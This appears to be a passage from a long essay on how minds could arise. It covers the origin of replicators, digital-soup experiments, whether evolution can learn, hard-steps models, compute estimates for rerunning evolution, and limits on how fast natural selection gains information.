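Yudkowsky writes in *The First World Takeover* (2008) that before there were replicators, how often you would see a thing depended on how easily it formed and how long it lasted. Each new thing was in effect a fresh random sample, and you would not expect to find one with 1,000 bits of optimisation anywhere in the universe. He grants that the samples were not quite independent, because stars made planets more likely and planets made pools of organic chemicals more likely. Still, no process was searching for new successes among things similar to earlier ones.

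He then supposes, for illustration, that the first replicator had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming and made 10¹⁰ copies of itself. The copying raises the chance of coming across the pattern to 10⁻²⁰. Yudkowsky thinks this big increase matters much less than the errors in some of the copies. Suppose that one copying error in 10⁸ produces a better replicator. Ten billion copies with one error each would then yield about a hundred better replicators, whereas the chance of the original pattern and the improvement arising together from scratch would have been 10⁻³⁸. On this account, the search through variants spread across the world, and few if any copies of the original molecule survive.

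No one knows the probability. Yudkowsky infers that it must be tiny because we see no sign of life around other stars, but a commenter on the essay asked why we should assume there is no life there.

*Constructor Theory of Life* (2014) argues that even crude replicators can start selection under laws of physics with no design built into them, as long as each kind leaves at least one viable offspring on average. A short strand of RNA might be enough, but nobody has watched a replicator arise from simple chemicals. In 2009 the biochemists Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce made a pair of RNA molecules that assemble each other, but they engineered the molecules and supplied ready-made pieces for them to join.

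A path through chemical networks might need less luck. What Kauffman calls an autocatalytic set is a group of molecules in which each one forms with the help of others in the group, so the group makes more of itself. As a mixture becomes more varied, the number of possible reactions grows faster than the number of kinds of molecule. If every molecule has a small fixed chance of speeding up any given reaction, a varied enough mixture will almost certainly contain such a set.

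It is less clear that these sets can improve. In simulations that the biologists Vera Vasas, Eörs Szathmáry and Mauro Santos published in 2010, the sets passed on variations too poorly for selection to have much effect. *An evolutionary process without variation and selection* (2024) responds to this kind of worry by arguing that such sets can accumulate adaptive changes without selection. Critics objected to calling this evolution. *Cumulative, Adaptive, Open-ended Change through Self-Other Reorganization* (2024) replies by mostly dropping the word "evolution" while still claiming that adaptive changes can accumulate without selection.

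### Self-copying programs from random code

Computers allow a cleaner test of whether replicators can arise without anyone designing them. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which can move a pointer, add one to a byte, jump, or copy a byte, among other operations. In each round, or epoch, the computer joins programs end to end in random pairs and runs each pair as a single program, which can overwrite any part of itself. It then cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup. The experiment has no fitness function to score the programs.

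Programs that copy themselves over their partners took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The team detected these takeovers by measuring how well the soup compressed, since repeated copies compress well.

The researchers also tested whether the takeovers could be explained by luck in the starting soup. Within 128 epochs, replicators took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs, but when the team planted a single handwritten replicator, it took over in 22 per cent of runs. Takeovers were roughly as common without mutations, and they occurred in about 50 per cent of runs when the team also fixed the pairings in advance. The team concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

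A follow-up from the same Google group undercuts that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF* (the name of the programming language), built a detector that tests directly whether a program can copy itself, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. Interacting programs produced their first replicator after an average of 5 million programs tested. Sampling uniformly random strings took 29 million, about six times as many. But when the group drew instructions half the time, sampling took only 450,000. One further adjustment, which made it easier for the copying pointers to start exactly one program apart, brought this down to 94,000. (The paper calls this 25 times more efficient than interaction, but its own counts give about 53.)

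So interaction is not an especially good way to find replicators in this system, though replicators need it to spread. The faster sampling had help from people who knew which bytes were useful. Knierim and colleagues compare it to a soup already enriched with the precursors of life. Chemists would have to determine whether the early Earth had such a soup.

Whether replicators arise depends heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, in which their shortest handwritten replicator was 60 bytes long. No replicators arose in billions of executions, even in a variant that allowed one of 25 bytes, yet replicators planted in either soup quickly took over. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the system relies on a fixed interpreter, the software that carries out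 the instructions. Replicators that arose without a designer therefore still depended on a designed machine that could copy bytes.

Replication is also a long way from intelligence. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, took a step in that direction by dividing 524,288 random programs into 32 groups and giving each group a polynomial to calculate. Programs that calculated it correctly had more chances to interact, but still had to copy themselves. Over a million epochs, programs emerged that did both. The first successful replicators used nearly all their bytes for copying, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. More compact replicators, which had room for arithmetic, then replaced them. Populations working alone on one hard problem consistently failed. They succeeded when programs from different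 groups occasionally interacted, so that solutions to easy problems could be built on to solve harder ones. Because the experimenters set the problems, this was partly breeding.

### Whether evolution can learn

Once replicators exist, evolution may become less blind over time. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that evolution can draw on past environments as a learner draws on experience, and that this might explain why its products look so intelligent.

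*Intelligent design without a creator* (Watson, 2017) gives the example of an animal's limbs. If a separate set of genes controls each limb, becoming taller takes several mutations, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off. But if selection has repeatedly favoured forelimbs and hindlimbs that match, mutations that link the two will have spread, because they made the favoured combination more common. A single mutation can then lengthen all four legs. Neural networks can store associations in much the same way, by strengthening the connection between units that are active together.

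In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) simulated the evolution of logic circuits and RNA molecules. They changed the goal from time to time, but built every goal from the same smaller subgoals. The populations then adapted quickly to new combinations of those subgoals.

Natural selection cannot favour a structure for benefits it has not yet produced. Kounios, whose thesis addresses this objection, agrees but argues that selection doesn't need to. The links between genes spread because they were useful at the time, and they help later only if new environments resemble old ones. Any learner depends on the same condition. Evolution can also fail in the same way as other learners, because selection may favour a quick fix that suits only the present environment. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, found that some of the remedies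 machine-learning engineers use against this problem, such as noise and a penalty for each connection, also work in simulated evolution.

The geneticist Michael Lynch has argued that there is little evidence that selection in nature promotes the ability to evolve. Adi Livnat, who replied to Watson and Szathmáry with Christos Papadimitriou, holds that mutation is less accidental than biologists assume, because genes that work together tend to become fused, and that this needs no inheritance of acquired traits. On any of these views, evolution still works without foresight, even if mutations produce useful bodies more often than they once did.

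The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked how much a learner of this kind could achieve in a realistic time. In his model, an organism is a rule *r* that gives a response, +1 or −1, to every situation *x*, and *f* is the ideal rule. If situation *x* arises with probability *D*(*x*), the organism's performance is

Perf(*r*) = Σ *D*(*x*) *r*(*x*) *f*(*x*).

A perfect rule scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and selection keeps one that does measurably better or, if there is none, one that does about as well. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if this process can get close to any rule in the class with a population size and number of generations that grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

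Evolution gets only an overall score, whereas an ordinary learner sees individual examples with the right answers. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that what can evolve in this model is exactly what someone could learn by asking only how well guesses correlate with the truth. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) restates this result. According to *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010), the equivalence still holds if the ideal slowly changes.

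Valiant's model treats evolution as a learner, but a severely restricted one. Suppose the right response depends on whether an odd number of certain signals is present, and signals appear at random. A learner who sees examples can treat them as equations and solve for the signals that count. Evolution can't, because every wrong choice of signals scores exactly zero, even one that is nearly right. The model leaves out sex and assumes that an ideal response exists, and nobody knows whether the abilities of brains fall within the class that can evolve in it.

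Animals that learn can also influence how their species evolves. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and biologists now call it the Baldwin effect. For example, a drought might leave a population of birds with only hard-shelled nuts to eat. Birds that learned to crack them would survive, and the population would last long enough for mutations to arise and spread that make cracking easier to learn. Eventually chicks could do it with hardly any practice. The learned skill does not pass into the genes, but it changes which genes are useful.

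In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated organisms that needed 20 connections set correctly, where having 19 right was worth no more than having none. A random genome had about a one in a million chance of getting all 20 right. They then let each organism inherit some connections as fixed and learn the others by trial and error, with up to 1,000 tries in a lifetime. Learning allowed selection to favor genomes that specified only part of the answer. Organisms with no connections fixed wrongly and only a few left to guess found the answer sooner and had more offspring, so correct settings spread within a few dozen generations.

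The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who named the Baldwin effect in 1953, accepted that it could happen but doubted it was important. Learning can also slow evolution, because if every bird learns to crack nuts quickly, a bird that hatches already knowing how gains very little. Many of the connections in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation remained open to learning for this reason. Dennett counts the Baldwin effect as one of his cranes, which seems right. It can speed up the evolution of minds, but only in animals that can already learn.

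### Which reading survives

Natural selection is still the only known route to a mind, if the route includes the accident or chemistry that came before selection and the learning that later sped it up.

Natural selection is probably the only likely unaided route to a mind, though this is unproven. The best argument for it is that a brain requires far more bits of optimisation than random sampling could supply in a universe of our age and size, so whatever produced the first one must have kept partial successes and built on them. Reproduction is not strictly necessary for this, but it stores each success in many places, so one accident doesn't destroy it, and it lets a huge number of variants be tried in parallel. A single network of springs does neither. But the argument covers only the rivals people have thought of, and one of those, natural induction, has been discussed under that name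 only since 2024. Someone who met an alien mind with no designers in its past should expect to find natural selection there, but could not be certain.

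## What evolution's success says about engineering a mind

If natural selection made minds without any foresight, then engineers, who have some, ought to be able to make them too. The roboticist Hans Moravec was already arguing this way in 1976. He compared AI to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before people built aeroplanes. This is the evolutionary argument for AI. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a short version in 2010, and *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines it in detail. Slightly simplified, it runs:

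1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

A brain is a physical object, so it is very hard to dispute that at least one arrangement of matter is intelligent, however unlikely its origin was. But Moravec and Chalmers wanted to show both that building a mind was possible and that it was feasible within decades. The second claim depends partly on how hard the task was for evolution.

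Shulman and Bostrom add a premise that Chalmers left implicit, that evolving human intelligence was not extremely hard. Two arguments then lead to the conclusion that engineers could build a mind. The first is that a problem a blind process could solve can't be too difficult for engineers. The second is that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun the relevant part of evolution, so engineers could produce a mind by brute force, even without any clever ideas.

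The claim about engineers needs its own evidence, because we can't learn how good AI researchers are from the history of life. Assuming too much about their ability is also a danger, because someone who expects researchers to solve even problems that were nearly impossible for evolution doesn't need the evolutionary argument at all.

### What every observer is bound to see

Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is that our having evolved may be no evidence for the added premise. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the inhabitants of any planet where it does evolve will find that evolution produced their ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be seen only where there are observers.

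To see what is in dispute, suppose that 1,000 planets have life and that you think two hypotheses are equally likely. If intelligence is easy to evolve, 1 planet in 10 produces a civilisation, for a total of 100. If it is hard, 1 planet in 1,000 does, for a total of one. All civilisations have the same population. You then take into account that you belong to a civilisation.

According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as everyone in an evolved civilisation. Under both hypotheses, every member of that class finds that evolution succeeded on their planet. That discovery was certain either way, so you should still think the two hypotheses equally likely.

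Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses that imply more observers. The hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily implies 100 times as many, so its probability rises from 50 per cent to about 99 per cent (100/101). Naively treating Earth as a planet picked at random from the 1,000 gives the same answer, because a random planet is 100 times as likely to have a civilisation if intelligence evolves easily.

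The self-indication assumption counts overwhelmingly against the hypothesis that intelligence had only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of evolving. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence made this hypothesis a trillion trillion times more likely, someone who accepted the assumption should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false.

The objection requires a universe large enough for at least one civilisation to arise on either hypothesis, as in the example. If there were only 1,000 planets and the odds were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, there would almost certainly be no civilisations, so the existence of one would count heavily against those odds, even for someone who rejected the self-indication assumption. The observable universe is far too small for events that rare to be likely, but many cosmologists think that the whole universe is far larger and possibly infinite.

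The self-indication assumption would rescue the evolutionary argument, but it also implies, implausibly, that if you give any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many people in your situation, you should be certain that you live in one. Nor does it straightforwardly favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because it counts only observers whose evidence matches ours. We appeared 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and see no aliens, and few civilisations would observe this if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere.

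The self-sampling assumption has problems too, since the answer can change with the class of observers you choose. Philosophers have not settled the matter. But even without the self-indication assumption, we can learn from traits that observers didn't need in order to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent of inhabited planets or on all of them. Civilisation can arise without echolocation, so finding it in bats on Earth makes the second view 100 times as likely as the first.

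### Crows, octopuses and two kinds of brain

Intelligence outside our ancestry is evidence of the same kind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses use tools and have good memories. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A captive crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem to have some sense of number.

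Humans could have evolved even if none of these animals had become clever. Shulman and Bostrom infer that evolving memory, learning and tool use from early nervous systems was probably not extremely hard, since it happened more than once.

Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 tested whether crows and people inherited the same circuits for intelligence. They examined the pallium, the part of the vertebrate brain that includes our neocortex. Biologists had disagreed about the pallium for decades. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrate animals* (2025) explains that one camp compared the wiring of adult brains while the other compared embryos. The new studies identified individual cells by their active genes, and used this to follow the brain's development as well as its finished structure.

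Birds and mammals have similar brain circuits, but the neurons in them form in different places and at different times in the embryo, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. The University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* reports this as the main finding of Fernando García-Moreno's team. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025), however, found that chickens share most of their inhibitory neurons, which damp down activity, with mammals and reptiles, while many of their excitatory neurons have diverged.

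This is good evidence that complex brain circuits can evolve more than once. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because it comes from studying how brains develop, not how well the animals solve problems. Birds and mammals also inherited many of the same brain parts from a common ancestor.

All the animal evidence has the same weakness, because octopuses, crows and people descend from an ancestor that already had neurons, which may have evolved only once. If that ancestor's nervous system was, by rare luck, unusually easy to extend, each of its clever descendants would have benefited. Similarly, eyes have evolved many times and look very different, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

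The other gap is between clever animals and humans. A crow's brain might work in a way that can't be scaled up, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess but be useless for anything else. In a set of slides, Shulman gives three options for someone who rejects the self-indication assumption: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from crows and chimpanzees to humans was very hard, or the common ancestor's brain arose by luck.

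Even if the last step was easy, a civilisation could expect to find that no other species had taken it, because the first species to do so may prevent the rest from following. Humans, for example, have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and may have helped to drive the Neanderthals extinct.

### The timing of hard steps

The dates of major events in evolution offer another way around the bias. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life had taken about half of the Sun's expected lifetime to appear. A star's lifetime has nothing to do with the pace of evolution, so he thought it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it typically evolved much faster, we should have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it typically takes much longer, and that we are on one of the rare planets where it evolved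 in time.

He proposed that the delay came from a few "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the time available. Suppose that a planet stays habitable for a time *T* and that intelligence needs *n* hard steps in order. Nearly all planets fail. On the few that succeed, every possible set of dates is about equally likely, because each step was about equally improbable at every moment. The dates therefore behave like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*, which on average divide it into *n* + 1 equal parts. So

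average date of step *m* = *mT*/(*n* + 1),

and the average time left after the last step is *T*/(*n* + 1).

If Earth is 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for another billion, *T* is 5.5 billion years and *n* is between four and five. Carter assumed life could last as long as the Sun, so he got only one or two.

The formula doesn't include how improbable each step was. A step that normally takes a trillion years leaves the same record as one that normally takes 10¹⁰⁰ years. *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one successful run, the times are 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but nobody could tell from the times which of the other three was the 100-hour lock.

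The model limits the number of hard steps. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did, so there can't have been hundreds of them. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step is likely to fall in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This counts against the idea that human brains needed a long series of lucky accidents in that period.

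In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) reversed the calculation by fixing the steps in advance and using their dates to estimate how long each would normally take. Their fullest version has four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sex and human intelligence. Before looking at the dates, they gave equal weight to every factor of ten in a step's expected duration, from a rapid bacterial generation to 10¹⁹ years. They then corrected for the fact that we could only have observed a history in which intelligence evolved.

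In one typical run with all four steps, 99.97 per cent of the final probability was on cases where Earth's chance of producing intelligence was below 1 in 100. About 89 per cent was on cases where it was below 1 in 10²⁴, in which case we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

These numbers depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Before any dates were included, the model's probability was 82 per cent that the chance of intelligence is below 1 in 100, and 29 per cent that it is below 1 in 10²⁴. The dates are evidence against steps that normally happen quickly, but they can't distinguish slow steps from absurdly slow ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that avoiding their conclusion would require capping the waiting times implausibly low. In a three-step version, even a cap of about 40 billion years per step would leave only a 10 per cent probability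 that the chance of intelligence is better than 1 in 10. They also acknowledge that the self-indication assumption would reverse their result, but they don't adopt it because they find its other consequences too strange.

Charles Lineweaver, who reviewed the paper in *A Lonely Universe*, saw no good reason to think that life elsewhere goes through the same transitions. If it doesn't, there may be easier routes to intelligence that life on Earth happened not to take. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection, arguing that if easier routes existed, most observers would have evolved by them, and we should expect to have done so too.

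### An Earth that was not ready

Carter could not think of a reason why easy steps would take so long. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, think geologists can easily supply one. For most of Earth's history there was too little oxygen for people to breathe. Mills and colleagues estimate that long-term human life needs at least somewhat over half of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago, after more than 90 per cent of Earth's history had passed.

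If we count from that point, humans don't look late, because they appeared 400 million years into a window of perhaps 1.4 billion. This doesn't show that the last step was easy, though, since a single hard step would fall that early nearly 30 per cent of the time.

Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Five candidates recur in the published lists: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems unique, and they are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts. But other lineages may have taken the same steps and died out. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done much the same thing within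 the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed.

The first lineage to take a step may also have stopped others from taking it, by occupying the niche or by changing the planet. For example, once photosynthesis had filled the air with oxygen, life probably could not have started again. So a step that happened only once was not necessarily improbable. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter.

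Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the last two steps could not happen until there was enough oxygen. They still found a probability of over 60 per cent that the chance of intelligence evolving was below 1 in 10¹². But this result depends heavily on how much probability they assigned to very slow steps at the start.

In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, the Earth scientist Andrew Watson (2025) accepts the delays but still argues for hard steps. (He is not the Watson who works on natural induction.) If the planet needs a total time *D* to adjust after the earlier steps, the average date of the last one becomes (*nT* + *D*)/(*n* + 1). Suppose *T* is 5.7 billion years and humans appeared four-fifths of the way through it. Without delays, the best fit is four steps. With 1.5 billion years of delay, the best fit falls to between two and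 three. His best candidates, besides our own origin, are photosynthesis and complex cells.

Telescopes may eventually help to decide whether evolution involved hard steps. If it did not, many planets with life should develop oxygen-rich atmospheres. On Andrew Watson's view, we will almost certainly not find such a planet. Oxygen alone would not prove him wrong, because it can build up without life, but oxygen together with methane would be much stronger evidence against his view.

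How hard AI is to build depends partly on which steps in evolution were hard. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to invent photosynthesis or the complex cell. If those were the hard steps, intelligent life could be extremely rare in the universe even though intelligence is fairly easy to build. A hard step is a concern for engineers only if it came in the evolution of brains. The evidence from animals leaves two obvious candidates, the first nervous systems and the final stage leading to human language and reasoning.

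### The cost of rerunning evolution

The brute-force version of the argument depends on an estimate of how much computing evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom started with 10¹⁹ insects, assumed each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (100,000), and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any one time. Simulating a neuron takes between about one and about 10¹⁰ operations (single pieces of arithmetic) per second, depending on how detailed the simulation is.

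They concluded that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to run a billion years of this in a single year, though their inputs seem to give 10³⁴ for the lower figure. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. Even another century of improvement at the historical rate would not close the gap.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated the total number of operations instead of the rate. She assumed that a typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 operations per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would do 10²⁵ operations per second. Roughly 10¹⁶ seconds have passed since the first neurons, which gives a total of about 10⁴¹ operations. The lower rate from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, sustained for a year,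 gives about 3 × 10⁴¹.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both estimates count only nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that evolution tested its animals in a complex world, which a rerun would also have to simulate. He thinks leaving this out could make the figure too low by many orders of magnitude. The figure could also be too low if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. If only one in a million Earth-like planets produces intelligence, we should expect to need a million reruns, or 10⁴⁷ operations.

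But the true requirement is probably lower. Much of natural selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and bigger brains often reduced an animal's fitness overall. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, in a simple artificial world full of graded puzzles. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this might reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and they know of no good way to tell which.

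The figure of 10⁴¹ operations was the most demanding of the six benchmarks Cotra took from biology, not her estimate of what AI would probably need. She thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that this much or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. Part of her evidence was AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game *StarCraft II* in 2019 using about 10²³ operations. At 10²⁵ operations per second, evolution did that much in a hundredth of a second. If engineers got no more out of each operation than evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons.

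### Machines that already exist

AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train their largest models, but a generous ceiling for 2026 is easy to calculate. Ten million chips, each performing 10¹⁶ operations per second without stopping for a year, would perform about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. No known training run comes near that ceiling, and Cotra's figure for evolution is about 30 billion times larger than the ceiling.

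The AI systems of 2026 can prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and can often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their existence settles much of the question of feasibility. People can still argue about whether these systems match humans at everything, but nobody now needs an argument from evolution to show that engineers can build powerful general intelligence. Moravec and Chalmers were right that it was feasible, and nobody had to rerun evolution by brute force to do it.

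It is harder to say what our success in building AI implies about evolution. That success is evidence, because a civilisation need not find AI easy to build. If workable designs for intelligence were as rare as Shulman and Bostrom's hard scenario supposes, engineers would have been unlikely to find one within a lifetime of the first computers. Their success therefore makes it less likely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to find any design at all.

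But the engineers, unlike evolution, could study brains, which loosely inspired artificial neural networks, and train their systems on an enormous amount of human writing and other human work. A student who learns calculus from a textbook in a year hasn't shown that calculus was easy to invent. Likewise, the resources used to train a modern AI system don't include those it took to produce the people it learned from. So a machine that took few resources to train is fairly weak evidence about how easily a worm's nervous system could become a human brain, and no evidence about whether photosynthesis or complex cells were likely to evolve.

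A much better test would be a system that reached similar abilities without any human examples, starting from something as simple as an early nervous system. We could then fairly compare the number of operations it used with evolution's 10⁴¹.

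## How a designer searches differently from natural selection

Engineers can learn from evolution's products, but they also search differently, and Alan Turing expected this to help.

In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. He expected the first attempts to be poor, so the experimenter would have to try one child machine after another. He compared this to evolution, with changes to the machine in place of mutations and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because the survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages". The experimenter also wouldn't have to wait for random mutations, since someone who can find the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

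### How slowly a good mutation spreads

Suppose a mutation gives its bearers 3 per cent more offspring than everyone else, so its advantage *s* is 0.03. That is large for a mutation, but it will probably disappear anyway. It starts in a single individual, who has on average 1.03 offspring. If the actual number varies randomly around that average, there is a 36 per cent chance of having none. The mutation can also die out in later generations while it is still rare. If *q* is the probability that it survives for good, then

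1 − *q* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*q*),

because it disappears only if the line of every one of those offspring disappears. When *s* is small, the solution is close to 2*s*, as the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading.

Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) uses the same mutation to show how long spreading takes. The ratio of bearers to non-bearers grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation. In a population of *N*, it has to go from about 1 to *N* up to about *N* to 1, which is growth by a factor of *N*². So

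generations to spread = 2 ln(*N*)/*s*.

For a population of 100,000, this gives 768 generations. Population size has little effect, since the figure for 500,000 individuals is only 875. The size of the advantage matters much more. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage needs 2,763 generations to spread through a population of a million.

The wait for the mutation can be even longer. If cells miscopy each letter of DNA once in 100 million copies, a particular error turns up about once every 100 generations in a population of a million. If each occurrence has a 6 per cent chance of spreading, it takes about 1,700 generations on average to get one that spreads, and then about 900 more for it to reach everyone. In a species with 25-year generations, changing one letter takes roughly 65,000 years.

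Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through 768 generations in less than 11 days, so evolution is not always slow. Selection can also act on many genes at once, so we can't infer how fast a whole population can improve from the time one gene takes to spread.

### How many bits per generation

We can measure the total in bits. If one individual in 1,024 carries some version of a gene and selection spreads it to everyone, the gain is 10 bits. Haldane showed that the number of deaths this takes does not depend on the strength of selection, because a weaker advantage means fewer deaths per generation but more generations. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), the geneticist Motoo Kimura then pointed out that this number, Haldane's "cost of selection", is exactly the information gained.

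This suggests a limit on how fast natural selection can work. If two parents have 16 children and only two of them survive to breed, selection picks one in eight, which is 3 bits. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a general version of this limit, first published in 1995. If couples have *c* children on average, the species can gain at most about log₂(*c*/2) bits of useful design per generation in the long run, or about 1 bit with four children per couple.

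The brain has to share this with the immune system and everything else, so Worden allows it less than 1 bit per generation. Over the past 2 million years, at 20 years a generation, that comes to less than 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. Worden concludes that nearly all the design in a human brain was already there in other mammals.

The physicist David MacKay had reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and then the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains about 1 bit per generation. If the survivors reproduce sexually, it gains something like √*G* bits per generation.

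Genomes of 10,000 random bits have an average of 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the worse half of the genomes raises the average by about 40. Sex then shuffles the survivors' genes, which restores much of the variation without lowering the average, so removing the worse half again raises the average by nearly as much. Mutation also restores variation, but once most bits are good, most mutations are harmful.

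Worden replies that fitness is more like a product than a sum, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes. But MacKay's cull depends only on how individuals rank, and if each bad bit cuts fitness by the same fraction, multiplying gives the same ranking as adding. Worden's argument is stronger for nerve cells, which have to connect to the right partners. A change in wiring that helps one brain may ruin another, and MacKay's result holds only if a good bit is good in nearly every genome.

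Yudkowsky ran into the same problem in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), where he tried to derive a limit on the size of a working genome from the speed limit. He argued that every harmful mutation eventually leads to one death or one failure to breed, because a milder mutation spreads further before selection removes it. Since mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million, he inferred that 1 bit of selection per generation could protect at most 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes.

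Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check this, and the results contradicted his calculation. Wei Dai, a reader who rewrote the program, found that the sustainable amount of genetic information grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would allow all 3 billion letters of the human genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky had apparently been wrong to assume that one death removes only one mutation. Those that die tend to carry more harmful mutations than average, so a single death can remove several. He added a warning to the post advising readers not to cite his calculation, though he still thought that roughly 1 bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

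Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolution's possible outcomes from what they would be without it. If selection settles *n* letters of DNA with certainty, that counts as 2*n* bits, and if it merely makes some letters likelier, it counts as less. The most a population can gain in a generation is

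*kN*⟨*C*⟩,

where *N* is the size of the population, ⟨*C*⟩ is the expected variation in fitness, also in bits, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The early limits amounted to ⟨*C*⟩ alone, so the new one is higher by a factor of about *N*.

Populations can get near this limit only if selection on each gene is weak. Suppose a new gene appears in one member of an asexual population of 100. The gene is guaranteed to take over only if its carrier alone breeds, which uses 6.6 bits of fitness variation and gains 6.6 bits of information. Much weaker selection would make the gene only slightly more likely to take over than by chance, but would gain up to 100 bits of information for each bit of variation used. Strong selection is wasteful because it mostly makes the gene spread faster, and only the outcome counts as information. In one simulation with 1,000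 genes, selection maintained 88 bits of information using 0.0012 bits of variation per generation, although each gene held less than a tenth of a bit.

With a population of 10,000 and modest variation in fitness, the formula allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a species could fill a tenth of the human genome's capacity in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

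One bit per generation is therefore not a fixed limit. Selection can quickly adjust a trait like height, which thousands of genes each affect a little. It is much worse at producing new machinery whose parts depend on one another.

### Changing many parts at once

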